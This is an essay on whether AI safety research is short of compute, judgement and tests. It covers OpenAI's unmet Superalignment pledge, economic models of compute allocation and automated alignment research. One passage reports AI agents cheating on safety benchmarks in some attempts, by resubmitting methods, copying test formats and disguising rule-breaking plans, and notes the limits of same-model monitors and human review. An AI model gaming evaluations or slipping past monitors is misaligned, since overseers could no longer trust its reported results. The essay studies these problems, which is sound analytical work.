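The demand for free chips doesn't show how much better the research would be with more of them. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing power tended to get more citations. A later study of papers from leading language-processing conferences reached the conclusion in its title, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026). Both results are weak evidence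 about whether more chips would improve AI safety research. Strong research groups attract both chips and citations, so the 2025 correlation may be a poor guide to what more chips would add, and a much-cited paper may do nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

### Three different shortages

People who say they lack compute may mean that they can't pay for chips, that they can't get enough linked chips or the engineers to run them, or that they aren't allowed to study the model they care about.

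A donor can solve the first problem quickly. Renting 80 H100s for a year at $3 an hour each costs about $2.1 million, so ten clusters as powerful as CAIS's would cost about $21 million, or 2% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI grants in 2026. The chips exist too, since Epoch AI estimates that the five leading AI developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute. If safety researchers still lack money for small experiments in 2026, the likely reasons are that no grantmaker has considered their projects yet or that funders think the projects aren't good enough.

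Getting 512 linked chips for two weeks is harder. AI companies compete for the same hardware, and SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) notes that Anthropic has told investors it buys most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. A researcher with a one-year grant can't easily plan that far ahead. She also needs engineers who can keep a large training run going when machines fail, and AI companies pay such people very well. More money helps, but an organisation may need a year or more to build the team, and the extra chips would sit idle until then.

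Safety researchers mostly can't buy permission to study a company's best model. Companies want to protect their trade secrets and stop anyone from stealing the weights, and a safety nonprofit can't offer enough to outweigh those concerns. METR got unusually deep access because Anthropic invited it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that AI companies don't pay METR but have given it access to models and let it use them for free.

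METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic could remove any non-public information and did remove most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that Anthropic had made important cuts. Readers therefore learned much more than they would have without the review, but they couldn't check METR's reasoning.

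Suppose the graduate receives a $2 million grant. She can now repeat her small experiments many times and, with a good engineer and some patience, might manage one or two large ones. But the grant doesn't help her find out whether a company's unreleased model hides its intentions after a mild penalty in training, because it doesn't give her access to the model. She might do better to take a job at the company, where she could get that access.

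### OpenAI's promise of 20%

Researchers inside a company can be allowed to study the best models but lack the chips to do it. In July 2023 OpenAI created its Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems smarter than people. It promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The co-founder Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike led the team, which later had about 25 people.

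*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company's Superalignment team never received anything close to the promised 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for more chips in between, but senior staff routinely turned down the team's requests. The team still published some work, including a paper on using a weaker model to control a stronger one, but one source said the lack of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

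The same source said OpenAI had never made clear how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and nearly all of it in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise in May 2024, when it disbanded the team that was waiting for the chips.

All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. The sources also disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, which Sutskever had supported. Another said it had been there from the start. But their account fits Leike's public statement when he resigned that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

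Even on a generous reading, the compute OpenAI promised would soon have been a small share of its total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023. A fifth of that is about 20,600, which would have been 1.2% of what OpenAI was using two years later. The promise would have been larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, as it may have. A company that wants to protect safety research while its compute quadruples every year should promise a share of the compute it has each quarter and state how it will calculate that share.

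### What companies disclose now

Anthropic's 6% is one of the few figures a company has published about safety compute. It covers a single week, and Gan notes that it relies on staff's best-effort labels. It is also a share of research compute, so safety's share of all the company's compute must be lower. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the share understates the effort that goes into safety, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. That is reasonable, since a team of theorists would add almost nothing to the figure. The figure also doesn't show whether safety researchers could have used more compute. A count of the safety teams' compute requests that the company refused would be better evidence of a shortage.

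Anthropic also says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, so that they can monitor figures like this one. Outsiders can estimate OpenAI's compute from the total electrical power of its data centres, which it has disclosed, but they can't tell from that total how much goes to safety. A White House accord that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 commits them to monitor their models and undergo audits, but it doesn't require any particular amount of compute for safety.

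Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing jobs, recording each job's chip-hours and details such as the user, model and data, and publish totals by type of use. They think this basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that with stronger audits the error could be about 6% even then. That may be accurate enough to check whether a company has cut capability research (work that makes models more powerful) from 66% of its compute to 20%, as in their example. It would be much less useful for checking whether a company uses 5% of its compute for safety research.

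### Should customers or capability research give up compute?

A company that uses more of its compute for safety research has less for other work. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, published a model of this tradeoff in November 2026. In the model, a single company starts by giving 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate coding to AI that beats top experts, with a 75% chance of losing control of AI along the way.

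A regulator wants to make that chance as small as possible. The regulator can reduce the value customers get from the company's AI over the 18 months by up to 11.5%, and can delay any stage of progress by up to 12 months. That value is proportional to the square root of customers' compute, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reduces it by 1 − √(35.2/45), or about 11.5%. The cut raises safety's share to 14.8%.

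Safety research builds up knowledge, S, which makes every later month less dangerous:

danger in a month = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

Gan assumes that half of the learning at the original pace needs no dedicated compute, because the company learns from the models it already runs. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, s:

growth in S each month = 0.086 × (½ + ½√(s/5%))

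At 14.8%, S grows about 36% faster than at 5%. After 18 months, S is about 0.56 higher, which makes the danger at that point about 43% lower. Adding up the danger over the whole period gives H, and the chance of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H), falls from 75% to 58%.

Safety work is also better done early, because the knowledge protects people for longer and customers lose less while the company has less compute and weaker models. Among plans that take compute only from customers, the best one Gan found gives safety more than a third of all compute at the start and returns it to 5% by halfway to the final level of capability. This cuts the chance of catastrophe to 51% for the same total loss to customers. If the chance at full speed is 25%, the same approach cuts it to 14%. H falls by about half in both cases, although the second drop looks much smaller in percentage points.

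The regulator could instead take the compute from capability research. This slows progress, which gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive. As a result, each unit of compute taken from capability research removes about 25% more danger than a unit taken from customers. But slower progress also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will free up when it is finished.

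The loss from that wait depends on whether customers could use those chips. If they could use all of them, their share of compute would jump to 95% at the end, and taking a unit from research would lose them 68% more in services than taking it from them directly, so it would be better to take compute from customers. If they could use none of them, taking a unit from research would lose them 6% less than taking it from them directly, and capability research should give up compute too. The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5% of compute.

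This threshold changes a lot with some of the inputs. When it is above 95%, capability research is the cheaper source, regardless of how much customers could use.

| Change to the model | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50% | 97.4% |
| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 116.0% |
| Customers can lose 34.5% of the value instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |
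| Progress is proportional to research compute, instead of to its square root | 41.1% |
| Full speed takes 9 months instead of 18 | 60.6% |
| The chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75% | 63.5% |

People who disagree about how likely catastrophe is can therefore still agree on who should give up compute, provided they know how the company uses its chips now. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went on things other than serving paying customers. The threshold passes 95% when capability research has more than 64% of compute, so Gan concludes from these accounts that the extra safety compute should come from capability research. But the 73% includes free users and other internal uses, so capability research's share could be below 64%.

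The catastrophe figures depend heavily on judgement. Gan took the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and set the value of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the chance to 40%, also from that example. The fall to 51% follows from those assumptions and is not evidence that safety compute works this well. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when AI reaches the final level. In a version where the danger continues, a similar plan that takes compute from customers still leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%.

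The model also doesn't include the number of researchers. In the model, nearly tripling safety's share of compute speeds up learning by 36% whether the company has 20 people who can design good experiments or 2,000. This is probably too optimistic for a human team, since most of the extra chips might go to experiments that nobody has time to think about. The model would better describe a company whose AI systems do most of the research, because more chips would then also mean more researchers.

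## If AI systems do the research, does the shortage move from people to computing power?

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) paid human safety researchers $150 an hour and ran AI agents on the same problems for about $4 an hour. The agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude, so anyone could run ten times as many by paying for ten times as much computing power. If agents can do everything a safety researcher does, money spent on computing power also buys research labour, and a field with enough money can't be short of researchers. It could still be short of computing power for its experiments, or of people who can tell whether the results are right.

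### How much extra research does extra labour produce?

The production function from earlier gives a rough answer. A field starts with 100 units of labour and 100 of compute for experiments, weighted equally. AI agents then multiply the labour by 100, while the compute for experiments stays fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output compared with before | Value of one more unit of compute, in units of labour |
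|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 10,000 |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 |
| 2 | 30 times | 10 |

If the elasticity is 0.5, output has almost reached its ceiling, and a further hundredfold increase in labour would add only about 1%. With an elasticity of 2, more labour would keep raising output for a long time.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of staff and research compute, which implies:

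ln(compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + a constant

The elasticity is the slope, which measures how strongly companies moved towards compute as it became cheaper relative to staff. They moved a long way, giving an estimate of 2.58. But a company with larger models may also need larger experiments, so a second version of the analysis counts experiments close to the size of the company's biggest training runs instead of raw compute. The cost of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate falls to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the example above, multiplying labour by 100 would raise output about 35-fold on the first estimate and not at all on the second.

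Both estimates come from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024 and applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption makes the number of frontier-sized experiments, one of the two inputs in the second version, constant. They warn that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

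Later work hasn't resolved the conflict. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still calls the evidence on compute mixed. It concludes that AI labour alone probably couldn't cause runaway progress if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that nobody knows whether they must. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* treats the tasks within AI research as complements, meaning that one task can't easily replace another (an elasticity of substitution below 1). It leaves the division of compute between agents and experiments to future research.

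### Agents and experiments compete for chips

AI agents run on chips that could otherwise be used for experiments, a trade-off the table left out. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) therefore separates the compute that runs AI researchers from the compute used for their experiments, and treats each as a possible bottleneck.

A hypothetical lab has 100 units of human labour and 100 units of chips. Each unit of chips used to run agents does as much work as 10 units of human labour, and the lab divides its chips between agents and other uses so as to produce the most research.

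| Elasticity | Share of chips for agents | Output (100 without agents) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16% | 127 |
| 1 | 45% | 174 |
| 2 | 90% | 302 |

The gains are much smaller than in the first table, partly because the agents are less productive and partly because the lab has to take their chips from experiments. If the agents became ten times as productive, a lab with an elasticity of 0.5 would cut the agents' share of the chips from 16% to 8%, because it would already have nearly all the labour it could use. A lab with an elasticity of 2 would give them 99%.

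### What has happened at Anthropic

Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Leading roughly means doing most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. None of the work was fully autonomous. According to IT之家, the company sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were, so Anthropic's models were grading work done by Anthropic's models. The rise since February is probably more informative than the 26% figure itself, if the method was the same in both months.

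METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed is better evidence because it comes from outside the company and measures the pace of progress. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data. Its central estimate was a speed-up of about 1.9 times, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

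A twofold speed-up is hard to reconcile with an elasticity of zero, because extra labour would then have achieved nothing without more experiments. It doesn't narrow the range much further, because an elasticity of 0.5 also allows output to double in the first table, though it allows very little growth after that. A much larger speed-up in 2027, without matching growth in compute for experiments, would be good evidence for a higher elasticity. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks.

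Researchers' productivity can also rise much more than the pace of research. Kwa, who works at METR but was giving his own opinion, argued that an eightfold rise in code output plausibly made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. If coding was half of their work and the elasticity is 1, the gain is √8, or about 2.8. The company's progress would speed up by less, since it also depends on compute.

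### What AI agents have done in safety research

These measurements cover AI development in general. Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could do one kind of safety research, finding training methods that reduce ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). They used small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

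For each failure, four agents surveyed the published research. Another five then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a method, wrote it up as a short paper before seeing any result, and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the trained model on three to five tests of the failure and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly fallen. The agents could read each other's results and improve on them.

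The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, proposed ideas for seven of the failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. For all seven failures, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

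The comparison is unfair to the humans, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing a result, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so partly reflects luck. More surprisingly, in 30 further runs, agents that started from a human idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction. So for this kind of problem, an experienced researcher's first idea seems to have added little.

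The cost was also low. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960. At $3 per chip-hour, 150 half-hour training runs would add about $225, though scoring them would cost extra. The total, about $1,200, is what one human participant would earn for eight hours. A nonprofit with a modest grant could afford both the labour and the chips for research like this.

In research on large models, by contrast, one two-week run on 512 chips costs about $516,000, which would pay for 129,000 hours of agents' work. A lab can't try 150 ideas at that price, so extra agents would help mainly by choosing which one or two experiments to run.

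### Which safety problems can agents work on?

Agents can try hundreds of ideas on a problem if a computer can score each attempt within minutes and the score is hard to raise without fixing the problem. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) calls such problems "number-go-up tasks". The table shows how well some problems fit this description.

| Problem | Can a computer score it cheaply? |
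|---|---|
| Making a model resist known kinds of jailbreak | Yes |
| Finding a flaw that researchers planted in a model | Yes, because they know the answer |
| Preventing failures that appear only after days of work by an agent | Possibly, but each test is slow and expensive |
| Telling whether a model means to deceive | Not reliably, since nobody can observe its intentions directly |
| Telling whether a safety method will work on a much smarter model | No, because the smarter model doesn't exist yet |

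Even good scores need checking. When Chen and colleagues let agents optimise for only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. They also caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but some copied the format of the tests or disguised a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the study reported as its best came from cheating. But the monitor that approved the agents' code ran on the same Claude model as the agents, so it may share their blind spots, and the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection.

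Some failures have no test because nobody has seen them yet, or because they were too minor in weaker models to bother measuring. Without a test, agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict new failures from those in earlier models, but someone would still have to decide which predictions are worth building a test for.

For well-defined problems that take little computing power to study, the shortage moves from researchers to good tests. Building a good test takes computing power, but mostly it requires someone who understands the danger well enough to know how a model could pass and still be dangerous.

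### Can AI systems supply the judgement too?

Agents might choose the questions as well as answer them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a small part of this ability by asking models which of two safety research proposals was better. The correct answers came from ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. They scored proposals written by Claude, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was confident and saw a large difference in quality.

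The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Guessing would give 50%, so the model's advantage over chance was a little over a third of the humans'. Most other models did no better than guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at general agentic tasks.

The test is small, and each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points. Human judgement also looks less impressive given that, as Baig and colleagues report, the researchers' preferences before discussion matched those of their peers only 53% of the time across all the proposals. The researchers had about six minutes to assess each proposal alone and four more to discuss it. Some of the models' mistakes may also be easy to fix. Fable 5 reached 69% on proposals that answered different questions. On proposals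 that answered the same question, models tended to reward the one that answered it most directly, despite instructions not to.

Other tests suggest that models are better at designing a study than at choosing what to study. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found that the newest models designed studies better than a leading political scientist's published work but mostly failed to pick better questions. They also cite broader analyses in which AI's judgement about experiments now exceeds that of human experts. If that is right, better-chosen experiments could make up for some missing chips. Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with what researchers went on to publish. The proposals matched the broad directions of each field but were much further off on specific approaches. (This test penalises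 a brilliant idea that nobody else has had, so it is a better measure of conformity than of taste.)

Chen and colleagues' agents were also fairly conventional. In the work on sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same basic approach, which already dominated the published research. Requiring more novel ideas gave mixed results.

Models are improving at smaller research decisions. Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. A shortage of human judgement may therefore not last for years.

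Judgement matters less when experiments are cheap, because a lab that can't tell which of two $1,200 projects is better can run both. It matters more when each experiment costs $500,000 and the lab can't run both, or when the choice is between theoretical arguments whose conclusions nobody can test.

### Who checks the results?

People can read only a small part of what agents do. According to IT之家, Anthropic's monitoring after the fact flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to a human, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Hiring ten times as many reviewers would raise the number to about 500, but the agents' work could also grow tenfold within months.

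Chen and colleagues' design reduces the need for checking, because a person can ignore most of the 150 attempts and study the few with the best scores. When research has no reliable score, a person can't narrow down the attempts this way. If 150 agents each write an argument that a new monitoring scheme is safe, and an expert needs a day to find the flaw in each one, checking them all will take her 150 working days, or more than half a year. Most of the experts who can do this are the senior researchers whom fellowships want as mentors and organisations want as managers.

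### Will safety get its share of automated research?

Safety research could fall behind capability research even if a company gave it plenty of agents. Suppose agents can do 90% of capability research and 60% of safety research, 100 times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Capability research would become about nine times as fast, but safety research only about 2.5 times. Even unlimited agents would barely speed up safety research further, because people would still have to do the other 40%.

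These percentages are invented, but there are good reasons to expect a gap in that direction. Companies can usually measure whether a new training method makes a model better at coding, but it's harder to measure whether the method makes the model more likely to deceive them in two years. Chen and colleagues worry that this will make alignment improve more slowly than capabilities.

More compute for safety would therefore help less than its supporters hope unless safety researchers also have good uses for it. It would help most with the slow tests in the table, which need many long runs. frmsaul wants the field to build far more benchmarks for safety research, as AI companies already do for capability research. These benchmarks would raise the share of safety work that agents can do. They might also teach models general research skills that speed up capability work, although companies are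 already working hard on those skills.

Outside groups have a further disadvantage, because companies can use their best models internally before anyone else can. A nonprofit could copy Chen and colleagues' method for the price of a laptop, but it would have weaker agents than a company's safety team.

### Is automated alignment research a plan or a hope?

frmsaul describes the use of AI to speed up safety research as the AI companies' main alignment strategy. Its supporters have a strong practical argument. If AI doubles or triples the pace of AI development, a human-only safety field can't keep up, since it takes years to train a senior researcher. Baig and colleagues, who found that models were poor judges of proposals, still think automating safety research might become necessary.

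The plan needs each generation of AI to help make the next one safe, and there is some early evidence that this can work. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce the ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. In about 60 hours, using only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. In a different test, agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. According to the blog Gaugr, they closed 97% of the gap between the starting performance and the best possible performance, for about $18,000, while two people working for a week closed 23%. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules.

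Sceptics can reply that all this evidence concerns problems where success can be scored. The agent working on Opus 4.8 was improving its result on the same audit that then measured its success, and the audit covered ten failures people already knew about. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers can be dangerous on problems that are hard to supervise, because people with flawed judgement won't notice the errors. A company might then release a dangerous model with more confidence than it would have without the research.

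Time is another difficulty. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, companies may have to rely on automated safety research before anyone knows how to check the hard parts.

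Automated alignment research is already a workable plan for known failures with good tests. It is still mostly a hope when the problem is deception by models that understand the tests, or when the methods must work on much smarter systems. A company could bring these harder cases closer to a workable plan by stating which results people must check, how long the checks may take, and what it will do if the agents produce more than people can review.

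A donor who expects the plan to work should pay for new tests, independent attempts to break them, and enough compute to run the slow tests. Ordinary small experiments need little extra money. A donor who thinks the plan is mostly a hope has more reason to fund human work on the problems without scores, and policy work that could slow AI development until people can check the results. Both should be willing to pay for tests that show whether AI research can be trusted, because the plan needs those tests to work and they would help reveal whether it is failing.

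A trainee risks spending a year on work that agents will soon do for the price of a day's wages. Someone planning to compare training methods for small models should probably give that job to agents now and work instead on the safety test used to compare the methods. She could look for ways a model might pass the test without being safe, or study a failure that nobody has yet measured. She will still need to run some experiments herself, because it is hard to recognize misleading results without having produced some.
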